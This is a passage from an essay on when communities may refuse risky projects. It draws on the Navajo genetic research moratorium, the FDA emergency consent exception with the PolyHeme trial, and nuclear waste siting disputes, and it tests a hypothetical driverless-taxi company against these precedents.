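*Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* sets out the case that this decision-making was fair and democratic because Key Haven didn't have to accept a risk it had rejected, and Oxitec could look for places with less opposition. It also reports the critics' reply that three federal agencies had claimed jurisdiction in turn, and that lobbying by the company and by environmental groups makes it doubtful whether the votes reflected what people wanted.

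The compromise was possible because the trial could be held in some places and not others. It was less clearly fair to the islands that got the mosquitoes. The board's chairman said that only two precincts in the county had voted no, so most people there had probably supported a trial. But only Key Haven had voted on holding a trial in its own streets. Elsewhere the vote was on holding one somewhere in the county, and a resident can favour that while hoping that it happens on another island.

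### The Navajo moratorium on genetic research

The Navajo Nation, the largest tribe in the United States, has refused genetic research on its territory since 2002. Its government has a legislature and a board that reviews research on human subjects. It also keeps a roll of its citizens, 399,494 by one count, so it largely avoids Hansson's problem of identifying the group.

The Navajo Nation imposed its moratorium mainly because its review board was receiving questions about genetic studies and had no policy for judging them. Tribal leaders consulted traditional healers and Navajo people with scientific training, then halted the research until the Nation had changed its research code. Claw, Dundas and colleagues (2021), in *Perspectives on Genetic Research*, also point to a history of exploitation and distrust. Outsiders had studied Navajo genetics since 1926. After the moratorium began, the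 neighbouring Havasupai discovered that Arizona State University researchers had also used blood the tribe gave for diabetes research to study schizophrenia and human migration. That discovery came too late to have caused the moratorium, but it suggests that the worry was reasonable.

The refusal is fairly narrow. The Nation later agreed to share health data from a study of uranium exposure in babies but still withheld genetic data and samples, according to Fronteras Desk's *Navajo Sign National Research Agreement*. The refusal also has drawbacks. Walter Phelps, a delegate to the Navajo Nation Council, said that the tribe was spending millions of dollars on cancer and diabetes care elsewhere. He added that the moratorium could become "a barrier when blood and tissue have to be collected" as the tribe expanded its own services, according to the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *navajo nation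 might just let geneticists study them after all* (2017). Indigenous people make up less than 0.05 percent of participants in genetic research worldwide, so medicine based on that research may serve them less well. One Navajo respondent to Claw's survey had several autoimmune diseases and wondered whether they were hereditary or came from uranium.

That survey, which ran from late 2018 to early 2019, also suggests that while the council and its advisers may have made an informed refusal in 2002, most of the public they represented had not. Of 690 Navajo respondents, 36 percent wanted to lift the moratorium, 18 percent wanted to keep it and 46 percent were unsure. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it. The researchers recruited people largely at public meetings, including some where speakers had mentioned the moratorium, so awareness among all Navajo people may have been even lower.

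That doesn't make the moratorium illegitimate. Representatives often decide things their voters haven't heard of, and on Christiano's or Estlund's account such decisions can still be binding. But the moratorium then gets its force much more from the Nation's right to govern than from the considered wishes of each citizen. Outside researchers have to treat it as a veto, since only the Nation can decide when its conditions for lifting the moratorium have been met.

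The Nation has been working on those conditions for years. By 2017 leaders, researchers and even medicine men were "pretty much in consensus" for allowing research, according to the Navajo Times' *Tribe may be ready to allow genetic research*. A working group began drafting a policy in 2018, but the pandemic interrupted it. The Navajo Nation Council's *An Action Relating to the Health, Education and Human Services* (2024), a bill to re-establish the group, included a policy statement under which the Nation would own anything the research produced and decide when to share data. The group was still reviewing a policy document in May 2026, according to the Council's *Approved Agenda* (2026). The moratorium began as a pause to write rules, and 24 years later it was apparently still in force.

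The moratorium covers research within the Nation's jurisdiction, but more than half of Navajo people live outside it. A Navajo woman in Phoenix can give a sample to a university there, and her genome will reveal something about relatives on the reservation. Spicer (2026), in *A workshop considering genetic research and data collection*, found it unclear who should approve such studies. The 36 people at the workshop discussed solidarity as a reason for tribes to review research on their citizens wherever it takes place. If a tribe could also forbid such a study, it would be limiting what a willing adult may do with her own blood, and the group's claim would conflict directly with the individual autonomy that medical consent protects.

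### Free, prior and informed consent

Many Indigenous peoples have less control over their land than the Navajo Nation does. International law has developed a standard for them called *free, prior and informed consent*. "Free" means without coercion, and "prior" means before the state approves the project. A people gives or withholds consent through its own representatives, so no individual member has a veto and the paralysis problem doesn't arise.

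The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, forbids governments to relocate Indigenous peoples or allow hazardous materials to be stored on their land without their free, prior and informed consent. For other projects, such as mines and dams, governments must consult the people concerned in good faith "in order to obtain" their consent. The declaration does not specify what happens if a government consults properly and the people refuse.

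When the United States endorsed the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2010, it took "free, prior and informed consent" to require meaningful consultation but not necessarily agreement. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had gone further in *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), holding that the state must obtain the Saramaka's consent for large projects with a major impact on their territory. James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on Indigenous rights, took a position between these in 2009. He denied that Indigenous peoples have a general veto, but thought that a significant, direct impact on a people's life or land creates a strong presumption against going ahead without consent, and that in some contexts the presumption becomes a prohibition. Courts can also protect a people without deciding whether its consent is required, as Norway's Supreme Court did in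 the Fosen wind farm case by relying on Sámi herders' right to their culture.

Those who favour a veto argue that consent means little if a government can proceed without it, and that a people negotiating that way will get poor terms. Their opponents reply that a country's other citizens also have a claim on its minerals and electricity, and that a small group shouldn't be able to withhold them from everyone. Anaya takes both concerns into account by giving a refusal more weight the more the people would lose. But someone has to judge the size of the loss, and if the government does that itself, the presumption may give little protection.

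A town that votes against driverless taxis can't automatically claim this right. Indigenous peoples governed themselves before the states around them existed, and those states often took their land by force, whereas an American town generally gets its powers from its state. But Anaya's idea that a refusal should count for more when the impact is direct and severe doesn't depend on that history. By that standard, refusing a taxi service would count for far less than refusing a forced relocation or a project that would empty a neighbourhood to make room for a data center.

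## When may people be enrolled in something they never accepted?

The Navajo Nation Council and the voters of Key Haven had time to consider what researchers were proposing. A person bleeding to death in an ambulance doesn't have that time and often can't speak, yet doctors can only find better treatments for severe bleeding by testing them on people in that condition. Since November 1996, an American rule called the *emergency research exception* (21 CFR 50.24) has let some trials enrol such patients without consent. A company that wants to deploy AI without the public's agreement might cite this rule as a precedent, because it lets researchers give people unproven products they never accepted.

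The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, wrote the rule because emergency medicine lacked good evidence. According to the FDA's guidance, *Exception from Informed Consent Requirements for Emergency Research* (2011, updated 2013), much standard emergency treatment had never gone through a proper trial, partly because the patients couldn't consent to one. Some of these treatments proved useless or harmful when researchers tested them. A strict consent requirement would therefore have a downside for emergency patients themselves.

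### What a trial has to satisfy

The Code of Federal Regulations lists the conditions in *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*. An institutional review board, the committee that approves research on people, must find that a trial meets all of them, and a doctor who takes no other part in the trial must agree.

The patients must be in a life-threatening situation, the available treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and a trial must be necessary to find out whether the new treatment is safe and effective.

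Getting consent must also be infeasible. The patients' condition has to prevent them from giving it, the treatment has to start before researchers could get consent from a legal representative, and there must be no reasonable way to tell in advance who will need the treatment.

Taking part must offer the patients a prospect of direct benefit, so the hope of helping later patients isn't enough. Animal studies and other earlier research must support that prospect. The risks must be reasonable given how ill the patients are and what standard treatment would do for them.

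The trial must be impracticable without the exception. The FDA expects researchers to use consenting patients if the results would also apply to unconscious ones, or if doing so wouldn't unduly delay the work. Some stroke patients are awake, so researchers may be able to test a stroke drug on them. But awake patients tend to be less ill, and a drug that helps them might not help someone in a coma.

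Researchers must still estimate how long after the injury the treatment can help, and spend part of that time trying to reach a legal representative who could consent. If they can't find one, they must try to reach another relative and ask whether he or she objects. A relative's objection keeps the patient out of the trial. Researchers also have to tell the patient or the family about the trial as soon as they can, and the patient may leave it at any time without losing care.

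The other conditions concern the public. Before the trial, the organisers must consult representatives of the communities where it will take place and of those from which the patients will come. These two groups can differ. For example, a trial of treatments for crash injuries may cover a whole city, but teenage boys are more likely than most residents to be enrolled. The organisers must also publish the plan, with its risks and expected benefits, and later the results. An independent committee monitors the data.

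### What happens when a community objects

*Community consultation* means a discussion with the affected communities before the board decides. The FDA distinguishes it from community consent, in which leaders would agree on their members' behalf. The agency doesn't accept community consent as a substitute for individuals' consent.

The FDA expects boards to consider any objections. If a board approves a trial despite objections from part of the community, the FDA advises it to record those objections and its reasons for going ahead. This advice isn't binding, but federal rules require boards to summarise disputed issues in their minutes. A board may exclude a group that objects, such as a religious sect, if researchers can identify its members. If a community objects strongly, the board may decide not to allow the trial there.

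Nothing obliges the board to do so, however strong the opposition. Tisherman (2018) notes that there is no standard for how much community support a trial needs. The board therefore only has to consider a community's opposition. The trial has to meet a long list of conditions, but the list would be the same if everyone in the community were in favour, so opposition doesn't create a presumption against the trial.

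An individual's refusal is much stronger, because she can veto her own enrolment. If a patient shakes her head, researchers must honour that, even if she is too badly hurt to give valid consent to one of these trials. This differs from the usual rule in medical law, under which a patient needs capacity to refuse treatment.

Consultation can change a trial even though the community has no veto. Tisherman, a trauma surgeon, led a study of rapidly cooling gunshot and stabbing victims to 10–15°C to give surgeons time to stop the bleeding. Two groups in Pittsburgh saw the possible benefit but doubted that the organisers were reaching the people most at risk, who were mainly young black men. The organisers left the experiment unchanged but expanded the consultation, adding a telephone survey in the neighbourhoods concerned and questionnaires in the trauma clinic. About 70 percent of respondents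 said they would take part or let a relative do so. *The ethical value of consulting community members in non-emergency trials conducted with* recommends consulting early in the design of a study, while researchers can still alter it or give up the plan to waive consent.

### The PolyHeme trial

A widely publicised trial under the rule tested PolyHeme, a blood substitute that Northfield Laboratories made from human red blood cells. Ambulances at the time carried saline, which restores blood pressure but doesn't carry oxygen. PolyHeme carried oxygen, suited every blood type and kept longer than blood, so it might have saved people who would otherwise have bled to death on the way to hospital. But CBS News' *Substitute Blood, Without Consent* reported that researchers had halted a trial of another company's substitute in 1998 after more than 20 patients died, although that company said there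 was no proof its product was to blame.

The FDA approved the PolyHeme trial in March 2003, according to The Scientist's *controversial blood trial continues*. The trial enrolled 714 patients at 29 urban trauma centres. Duke Health, which ran one of the centres, reported that 350 patients were assigned to PolyHeme and 364 to standard care. Crews gave the first group PolyHeme and the second group saline on the way to hospital, a median journey of 26 minutes. At the hospital, patients in the saline group could have blood straight away, while those in the PolyHeme group kept receiving PolyHeme instead, up to six units in the first twelve hours after the injury.

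Three bioethicists, Kenneth Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson, thought this second phase broke the rule. They explained why in an open letter to review boards, which the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee attached to a letter to the FDA (Grassley 2006). They supported research without consent in emergencies and had no objection to the ambulance phase, since saline can't correct severe blood loss and paramedics had nothing better. But hospitals had blood, the standard treatment. The three accepted that nobody knew whether blood or PolyHeme was better for these patients and that a trial comparing them was worthwhile, but they thought it needed consent.

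The argument for the hospital phase was that blood was also "unsatisfactory" in one sense, because researchers suspected that transfusions contributed to organ failure. The letter's three writers replied that if every imperfect treatment counts as unsatisfactory, the exception will cover far too many patients. That seems right, because the exception is easiest to justify when a patient has little to lose by missing the usual treatment. They also suspected that the twelve hours reflected the needs of soldiers stranded far from a blood bank. If so, city patients were taking an extra risk for other people's benefit.

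Several review boards had already withheld approval for the same reason. The rule requires a trial's sponsor to report a board's refusal to the FDA and to other boards considering the trial, but Kipnis, King and Nelson couldn't confirm that the sponsor had done so. A board might therefore have approved the trial without knowing that another had turned it down.

Thirty days after their injuries, 13.4 percent of the PolyHeme group (about 47 people) had died, compared with 9.6 percent of the control group (about 35). The difference wasn't statistically significant. A rough 95 percent confidence interval from those figures runs from one percentage point fewer deaths with PolyHeme to eight or nine points more, so the trial left open whether PolyHeme increased deaths. The investigators still thought its benefits outweighed its risks where patients need blood and none is available. But because the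 trial combined the two phases, its death rates can't show how PolyHeme would have done in the ambulance alone.

Residents could opt out by wearing a light-blue bracelet with the words "I decline the Northfield PolyHeme Study". The rule doesn't require this, but the Denver coordinator said the team felt obliged to offer it, according to Relias Media's *Ethical questions raised by emergency blood trial*. Few people asked for a bracelet. At a health fair in Berwyn, Illinois, only one of 57 residents objected on the response form, CBS News reported.

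Such figures may reflect who turned up more than what the public wanted. A Chicago hospital's meetings drew between zero and five people on average, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Grassley Questions FDA’s Sanction of Blood Substitute Study Without Patient Consent* (2006). Researchers in Oregon suspended their part of the blood substitute trial because too few people came to meetings for the researchers to get local approval. Senator Grassley asked why Americans should have to wear a bracelet at all times to keep out of an experiment.

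The FDA issued draft guidance in August 2006, and *FDA Reviewing Informed Consent Rules*, by Agres, reported the agency's plans for a public hearing that October. The final guidance, issued five years later, was closer to Northfield's reading than to the one in the letter. Under that guidance, a treatment that works is still unsatisfactory if it has serious side effects or a poor survival rate.

### Would the patients have agreed?

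The exception is easier to defend if most of the patients would have said yes. *Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials* (Feldman, Hey and colleagues, 2019) covers surveys that 27 of these trials had submitted to the FDA, with answers from 42,448 people. Of the respondents, 58.4 percent approved in principle of enrolling patients without consent. More approved of enrolling a family member (68.6 percent), being enrolled themselves (73.0 percent) or holding the trial in their community (86.5 percent).

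Not every survey asked every question, so part of the gap may reflect who answered. But Lecouturier, Rodgers and colleagues (2008), in *Clinical research without consent in adults in the emergency setting*, had found something similar in earlier American surveys. About half of the respondents didn't agree with research without consent in general, yet a higher share would have taken part themselves. Someone can expect to be glad of a new treatment and still not want researchers to have the power to decide for everybody. Because the wording matters a great deal, a company that wanted to show support for an AI system would get more favorable answers by asking residents about a trial in their town than by asking about deployment without consent.

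The surveys also under-represented the people most likely to end up in a trial. Feldman and colleagues found that African Americans made up 29 percent of patients at American sites, where the trials recorded race, but 17 percent of the Americans surveyed. Men made up 66 percent of patients and 43 percent of respondents. Approval was lower in surveys with more black or male respondents, so the overall figures probably overstate approval among the people who bear the risk.

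The Indian Health Service had foreseen part of this problem when it commented on the draft rule. According to the FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II 61 FR 51498* (1996), the Service warned that many minority and poor communities distrust research and contain more people who would refuse. If researchers waive consent there, they will enrol more people against their will. The Service recommended considering another site if such a community didn't agree to host a trial.

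One of these trials, PAMPer, gave plasma to badly bleeding patients during helicopter transport and lowered the death rate by almost ten percentage points. For *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey on exception from informed consent*, Campwala, Guyette and colleagues (2020) interviewed 93 patients and relatives from the Pittsburgh site, representing about 70 of its 169 enrolments. None had heard of the trial through community consultation or known that they could opt out, but 90 percent were glad of the enrolment.

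This is some evidence that most people don't feel wronged afterwards, but there are reasons to discount it. Only about a quarter of the surviving patients with working contact details took part. Forty-one patients had died, and relatives of only nine of them answered. Approval also depended on the trial's result. Before hearing the result, 88 percent agreed with the lack of consent in their own case. That rose to 95 percent once they knew that plasma had saved lives, and fell to 80 percent when the interviewer asked them to imagine that it hadn't. Eight people (8.6 percent) said they would have opted out if they had known how.

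More recent organisers have tried harder to reach people beforehand. *Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* (Lewis, Israel and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that compared two sedatives in 2,365 critically ill patients who needed a breathing tube between 2022 and 2025. People viewed the trial's social media advertisements more than 1.2 million times, and its website explained how to get an opt-out bracelet. Its nine town halls drew 156 people in total. Of 789 patients and relatives who answered surveys in waiting rooms, 92 percent agreed with running the trial without consent or were indifferent. Doctors already used both drugs routinely, so taking part added little risk, and people might be much less accepting of something like PolyHeme. The work took about $18,800 and 139 staff hours per site, an expense that a company deploying AI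 across a city could easily afford.

### Missing consent and overridden refusal

Some people who read the draft rule in 1995 thought the FDA wanted to waive consent because patients would refuse if asked. The FDA replied that it "would not consider writing a rule" that waived consent for that reason, and that doing so would be unethical. The exception covers people who can't answer, and it doesn't let researchers override someone who has said no.

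This distinction may not matter much to the patient. If 73 percent of people would agree to their own enrolment, up to 27 percent of the patients in a trial might have refused or hesitated. A patient who would have refused ends up in the trial against her wishes, whether or not she was able to say so. Of roughly 90 comments on the draft, 16 opposed it, mostly from individuals who thought consent should never be waived.

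The best reply is that researchers with an unconscious patient have to guess what she would want. If they enrol her, they may go against her wishes, and if they don't, they may deny her a treatment she would have wanted to try. Enrolling her can be an honest attempt to do what she would want, provided most people in her position would agree. Once she has said no, researchers no longer have to guess, and enrolling her can't be an attempt to follow her wishes.

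Richard Gamelli, who was due to lead the PolyHeme trial at Loyola's hospital near Chicago, defended it by telling CBS News that rescuers don't ask crash victims whether they want to come out of the car. The comparison supports ordinary emergency treatment better than research, because a rescuer does what seems best for the victim, whereas a trial assigns treatments at random. The public seems to notice the difference. In one survey that Lecouturier and colleagues reviewed, 83 percent of emergency patients accepted an experimental drug without consent when a doctor used it outside a study, but only 70 percent did when it was part of a randomised trial.

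The argument from guessing also depends on researchers making a real effort to find out who objects. Otherwise they could keep consent "missing" by making refusal difficult. The FDA encourages opt-out schemes but leaves them to each review board, and existing schemes are weak. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Opt Out of Trauma Research* offered a bracelet but warned that people who requested one might still end up in a study, in which case the hospital wouldn't use their information. In three surveys that Tisherman cites, only 5 to 10 percent of the public knew about the trial in question.

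A low number of opt-outs is poor evidence of agreement. *Feasibility and experience of using exception from informed consent in a pilot*, an account of a 50-patient trial of oestrogen for trauma, reported that nobody had opted out. Perhaps everyone was content, but the PAMPer interviews suggest another explanation, that hardly anyone knew they could opt out.

### Could an AI deployment qualify?

The emergency research exception covers medical products, so it wouldn't legally apply to driverless taxis, but its conditions are still a useful test of the company's case for entering the imagined town after losing the vote. The case fails that test because the residents have already refused. Even if the company argued that too few residents had voted for the result to count, and that most of the town's consent was missing rather than refused, it would still have to meet the other conditions.

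The first requires a life-threatening situation. Twenty injuries a year among 50,000 people is a risk of about 1 in 2,500 for each resident, which is worth reducing but isn't an emergency for any of them. Human drivers injure people, so they might count as an "unsatisfactory" alternative under the FDA's broad definition, but they probably wouldn't under the stricter one that Kipnis, King and Nelson defended.

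The company would also have trouble showing that it needed an experiment. The exception is meant for finding out whether a treatment works, and the company says it already knows that its taxis prevent injuries, which would make a trial unnecessary. If it does need a trial, it can't yet be sure of the benefit it cites to justify going ahead.

Consent is clearly feasible, because residents are conscious, they have months to decide, and their council is easy to reach. Nobody can say which twenty people the taxis would spare, just as nobody can predict who will need a transfusion after a crash, but the company knows whom it would be exposing to risk, since they are the people who would share the roads with its cars. If it can't collect 50,000 signatures, that is because there are so many people, not because they are unable to answer, and a vote is a normal way to deal with that problem.

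The taxis do better on direct benefit, because safer roads help most people who use them. But a taxi driver who loses her job gets the same small reduction in risk and is probably still worse off.

They fail the practicability condition if a neighbouring town is willing to have them. Results from that town would largely carry over, so on the FDA's reasoning the company should go there first. If every town refused, the condition would be easier to meet, but it would be odd to treat a refusal as weaker because other people shared it.

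A company could most easily meet the conditions on consultation, publication and independent monitoring. It could hold meetings, publish its crash data and pay for an outside committee with the power to halt the service. But under the rule, these are additional protections for people who already meet the earlier conditions. A company that consulted thoroughly and then went ahead would be providing the exception's safeguards without the emergency that justifies the exception.

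The last obstacle is that residents who object to driverless taxis can't withdraw without giving up the roads. A patient enrolled in a trial while unconscious, by contrast, can withdraw when she wakes up, and a relative can object before it starts.

The company might instead turn to a newer exception, in force since January 2024, which covers research that poses no more than minimal risk and doesn't require community consultation. *FDA Exception from the Requirement to obtain Informed Consent* explains that a review board can waive consent for such research entirely, under limited conditions. Taxis safer than ordinary drivers might meet the minimal-risk standard, since American rules measure it roughly against the risks of daily life. But *Disentangling informing participants from obtaining their consent* points out that the waiver must also not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare,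 and it is hard to see how overriding people who had already voted no could meet that condition. The same paper notes that a waiver without any notification takes away people's opportunity to voice their concerns.

Some AI systems would come much closer to qualifying for the emergency exception. Suppose an ambulance service wanted to test software that listens to emergency calls and warns the dispatcher of a likely cardiac arrest. The patient is unconscious, treatment can't wait, and nobody can predict who will collapse. Researchers have planned a trial of a related technology, a phone app meant to get more bystanders to try resuscitation. *Protocol for a parallel-group, superiority randomized controlled trial of the PulsePoint mobile* reports that three review boards approved the trial without individual consent, and that one of them, at Ohio State University, required a community consultation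 first. Of the 187 people who answered the online survey in Columbus, 95 percent were comfortable with the plan or neutral, and fewer than 4 percent raised concerns about the lack of consent.

If a town voted against the call-listening software, a review board applying the emergency rule would have to weigh the vote but could still approve the trial. The board couldn't let researchers include anyone they knew had personally refused. The ambulance service could keep a register of objectors' phone numbers and leave the software off for calls from those numbers, although it would sometimes miss an objector who collapsed somewhere else.

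## What happened where communities could refuse nuclear waste?

Emergency trials can go ahead over a community's objections partly because the patients can't wait. But used nuclear fuel can sit for decades in steel and concrete casks beside the reactor it came from, which gives governments time to ask communities whether they would take it. Several governments have asked, and they have dealt with refusals in very different ways.

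Used fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and most countries with reactors plan to bury it in a repository. Payne, who helped redesign Britain's search for a site, describes a repository in *Principles for siting a nuclear waste repository* as a facility a quarter to half a mile underground, where canisters and rock keep the waste away from people. The United States keeps its used fuel at more than 70 reactor sites, and a national repository would let those sites clear it. Everyone who used the electricity would benefit, but one district would get the construction, the shipments, the risk of a leak and a reputation for holding nuclear waste. So each district has a reason to want the repository somewhere else, even if all agree the country needs one.

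*Consent-based siting* means placing a hazardous facility only in a community that agrees to host it. The United States turned to this approach only after trying another.

### Nevada's veto

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 let a state veto a repository on its land. But the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which campaigns for local decision-making, pointed out that Congress could override the veto by a simple majority in each house. Refusing therefore got a state little more than a hearing, because most members of Congress came from states that wanted to get rid of their waste.

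The original plan was for two repositories, partly so that one region would not carry the whole burden. *Lessons from the Nuclear Waste Negotiator Era of the 1990s* (Bowen, 2024) describes how that plan collapsed. In May 1986 the energy secretary shortlisted sites in Nevada, Washington and Texas for the first repository and suspended the search for a second. Many people attributed the suspension to pressure from eastern states. In December 1987 Congress made Yucca Mountain in Nevada the only site the Department of Energy could study. Members had introduced at least 28 bills on nuclear waste that year, but none contained the wording that named Yucca Mountain, which negotiators added to a budget bill. The Speaker of the House came from Texas and the majority leader from Washington, and Payne reports a widespread belief that they used their influence to spare their own states. Al Swift, a congressman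 from Washington, said the bill showed what could happen to a small state "when 49 other states decide it's a target".

President George W. Bush recommended Yucca Mountain in February 2002, and Nevada's governor, Kenny Guinn, vetoed it on 8 April, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). AIP, a physics organisation, reported that Guinn called the project "extremely bad science, extremely bad law, and extremely bad public policy". Nevada had no reactors, while 31 other states did. The Senate overrode the veto by 60 votes to 39, according to Physics Today's *Senate Approves Yucca Mountain, but Nevada Continues to Fight* (2002). U.S. Congress' *Public Law 107–200* (2002) approved the site that July.

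The repository never opened. The department applied for a licence in 2008, but President Obama cut the project's funding, and Nevada's members of Congress, from both parties, have blocked further funding since 2010. One of them, Harry Reid, led the Senate majority from 2007 to 2015. People still disagree about whether the mountain is suitable. Fred Dilger, who runs Nevada's nuclear projects agency, told Payne that the area is seismically active and water moves through the rock. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had concluded by 2015 that the design met most of the safety rules, although the department lacked the necessary land and water rights.

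The 1987 law also created a nuclear waste negotiator to look for a willing state or tribe, which could explore the idea and withdraw at any time. By April 1993, 29 counties and tribes had applied for money to study hosting a temporary storage site. No governor volunteered, and several obstructed the process. A citizens' group in Fremont County, Wyoming, recommended further study and a countywide vote, but the governor would not let the county continue. In Grant County, North Dakota, the commissioners who had agreed to a study faced a recall and lost their seats. The negotiator's office closed in January 1995 without an agreement.

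Governor Michael Leavitt of Utah opposed a study in San Juan County, arguing that places that had been studied were more likely to end up with the waste, as Yucca Mountain showed. If he was right, overriding one state's refusal makes other places refuse sooner. A county loses little by considering a proposal if it believes it can withdraw at any time, but refusing immediately is safer if it suspects that Congress won't let it withdraw.

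### Places that could leave

Sweden's nuclear industry began much as the American government had. In the early 1980s it sent drilling crews to places with promising rock, and residents blocked some of them. In 1992 its waste company, SKB, wrote to every municipality asking for volunteers. Two in the far north, Storuman and Malå, agreed to preliminary studies. Residents then voted against going further, with about 70 percent opposed in Storuman in 1995 and 54 percent in Malå in 1997, and SKB left both municipalities.

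SKB then concentrated on places in or near municipalities that already had nuclear plants. In 2009 it chose Östhammar, a municipality of about 22,000 people north of Stockholm where the Forsmark plant is located. Östhammar had planned a referendum, but according to Payne support was so strong that the elected council made the decision instead. The council voted 38 to 7 in favour in October 2020. Before the vote, the process had stopped while experts examined research suggesting that the copper canisters might corrode faster than SKB expected. The government approved the repository in 2022, and construction began in 2025.

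Sweden's municipal veto isn't legally absolute either. The government may override it for a repository of exceptional national importance if there is no suitable alternative. So the Swedish and American laws differ less than their results do, and the more important difference may be how people expected those laws to work. SKB had stopped pursuing sites in two municipalities that said no, and Östhammar could reasonably expect the same treatment.

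Britain has also promised since 2008 to build a waste repository only where a community is willing, but it still has no site. In January 2013, two district councils in Cumbria, near the Sellafield nuclear complex, voted to stay in the search. The county council voted 7 to 3 to leave, which ended the search there because ministers had promised to go ahead only if both levels of local government agreed. Under rules published in 2018, councils can withdraw an area at any time before the area holds a formal test of public support, such as a referendum.

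Lincolnshire used its right to withdraw in 2025. The developer had first considered a disused gas terminal on the coast at Theddlethorpe, but that January it began considering farmland inland instead. The district council decided to pull out that spring, and the county council, newly won by Reform UK, followed in June. Residents never got their vote on the repository. Moving the site from an industrial plot to open farmland is the sort of change that a right to withdraw is meant to protect people from, though supporters of the project could complain that the two councils threw away several years of work before anyone knew what the public thought.

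### A joint agreement in Ontario

In 2010, Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization, which the nuclear companies fund, asked communities to volunteer to host nuclear waste. It narrowed more than twenty candidates to two areas in Ontario and said both the municipality and the First Nation in whichever area it chose would have to agree.

The first area was near Ignace, a town of about 1,200 people in the north-west of the province. In April 2024, 77 percent of those who took part in a community vote were in favour, and the council accepted in July. Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation voted that November to continue, and the organisation chose the site ten days later. The Nation said that its vote approved only the next stage of studies, not the repository, and that it would run its own approval process. This is a more careful approval than a referendum usually produces, because it covers only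 the part of the project that people know enough to judge.

In the other area, only 51 percent of voters in the municipality of South Bruce voted yes. The Saugeen Ojibway Nation, whose agreement the organisation also needed there, had not decided. In 2020 its members had voted 1,058 to 170 against a different repository, planned beside Lake Huron for waste that was less radioactive. Ontario Power Generation had promised not to build that repository without their consent, and it dropped the plan.

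Not everyone with a claim to the Ignace site was part of the agreement. Eagle Lake First Nation argued in Federal Court that the land is in its territory too and that the organisation should have sought its consent. Chiefs of the Nishnawbe Aski Nation, which represents 49 First Nations further north, had already opposed the project because of the risk to rivers and along transport routes. Ignace will receive about C$170 million over several decades, although the site is about 40 kilometres away, outside the town's boundary. The organisation couldn't realistically give everyone along the route a veto, but it had in effect decided whose refusal would count.

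### Switzerland takes the veto away

In 1995 voters in the small Swiss canton of Nidwalden narrowly refused a repository for the less radioactive kinds of nuclear waste under a mountain called the Wellenberg. The developer then asked only for an exploratory tunnel, and in 2002 voters refused that by a wider margin.

Parliament then removed the veto from every canton. Under a law in force since 2005, the national government licenses a repository, parliament must approve the licence, and citizens can force a national referendum by collecting 50,000 signatures. According to Payne, the Swiss never planned to ask a community's permission after that. They looked for the best rock and held long discussions with people in the candidate regions about their worries and how the area should develop. In 2022 the national waste organisation proposed a site north of Zurich, close to the German border, and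 it applied for a licence in 2024. People in that area can object, negotiate and vote in any national referendum, but they would make up a tiny share of the electorate.

### When an offer of money lowered support

In 1993, two years before Nidwalden's first vote, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 residents of the area around the Wellenberg. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997) reports that 50.8 percent were willing to accept a repository in their community. The economists then asked the same people whether they would accept it if parliament paid every resident of the host community. Respondents were offered about $2,200, $4,400 or $6,500 a year, and support fell to 24.6 percent.

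The size of the offer made no clear difference. When the researchers raised it for everyone who had turned it down, only one person switched to yes, which counts against the idea that people were holding out for a better price. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee also considered whether people took a large payment as a sign of danger, but only about 6 percent of respondents said they saw such a link. They argued that money had *crowded out* a sense of duty. Someone would accept the waste because it has to go somewhere and the experts had picked her village, but once the government offers to pay her, she no longer feels that she is doing her share.

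Everyone in the survey answered the unpaid question first, so some people may have changed their minds simply because hearing the question twice made them think harder. A control group that heard the unpaid question twice would have shown how much of the fall in support was due to money. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole argued in 2003 that a reward can put people off because it reveals what the person offering it knows about the task, and people may react to that signal without reporting it in a survey. The offers were also hypothetical. When the developer made a real offer of annual payments to Wolfenschiessen, the village at the foot of the Wellenberg, a community meeting accepted the repository in 1994, but the rest of the canton refused it.

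American surveys have found smaller effects. In one by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues (1990), offering Nevadans tax rebates of up to $5,000 a year made no significant difference to support for Yucca Mountain. Richard Stallings, the second nuclear waste negotiator, told Bowen that he could offer a package worth about a billion dollars, and that some politicians called it wonderful but couldn't face the next election if they took it. So money often fails to increase support, but there is much less evidence that it usually reduces it.

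Whether compensation answers a refusal depends on what people were objecting to. If villagers object because they would take the whole country's waste and get nothing for it, an annual payment partly meets the objection. If they think the waste will leak into their water, the payment doesn't make a leak less likely, and a better design or the power to inspect the site would help them more. Likewise, in the imagined town that voted against driverless taxis, an offer from the company to resurface the roads would do nothing for a taxi driver about to lose her job, but several years' wages might.

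In 2009, before the repository site was chosen, SKB agreed to put up to 2 billion kronor into development in Östhammar and its rival Oskarshamn, with three-quarters going to the one not chosen. Neither council could make more money by winning, so it is hard to call the payment a bribe. An offer looks much more like a bribe if it depends on the community agreeing, if the community is too poor to refuse, or if the person who agrees gets credit for a deal that leaves the waste with others.

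### The American offer of 2026

A current offer in the United States raises this last worry. In January 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) invited states to host "innovation campuses" for the nuclear industry. It asked for sites with enough land for uranium enrichment, reactor testing, reprocessing and waste disposal, and with strong support from state and local government. Payne says the invitation tied federal backing for the more attractive projects to hosting a repository.

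The Department of Energy received 28 applications from 26 states and signed memorandums in July with Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho, according to its *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced* (2026). It estimated that a campus could bring up to $50 billion in investment and nearly 25,000 jobs. West Virginia joined later, Young reported in *W.Va. Becomes 6th State In Nuclear Initiative*. On 1 December the department announced that Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma would move on to drafting host agreements, according to KSL's *Utah moves 1 step closer to hosting nuclear energy campus*. Politicians had avoided nuclear waste for decades, but Republicans were now "competing to bring it home", Portuondo wrote in *Why some Republicans want to bring nuclear waste home* (2026).

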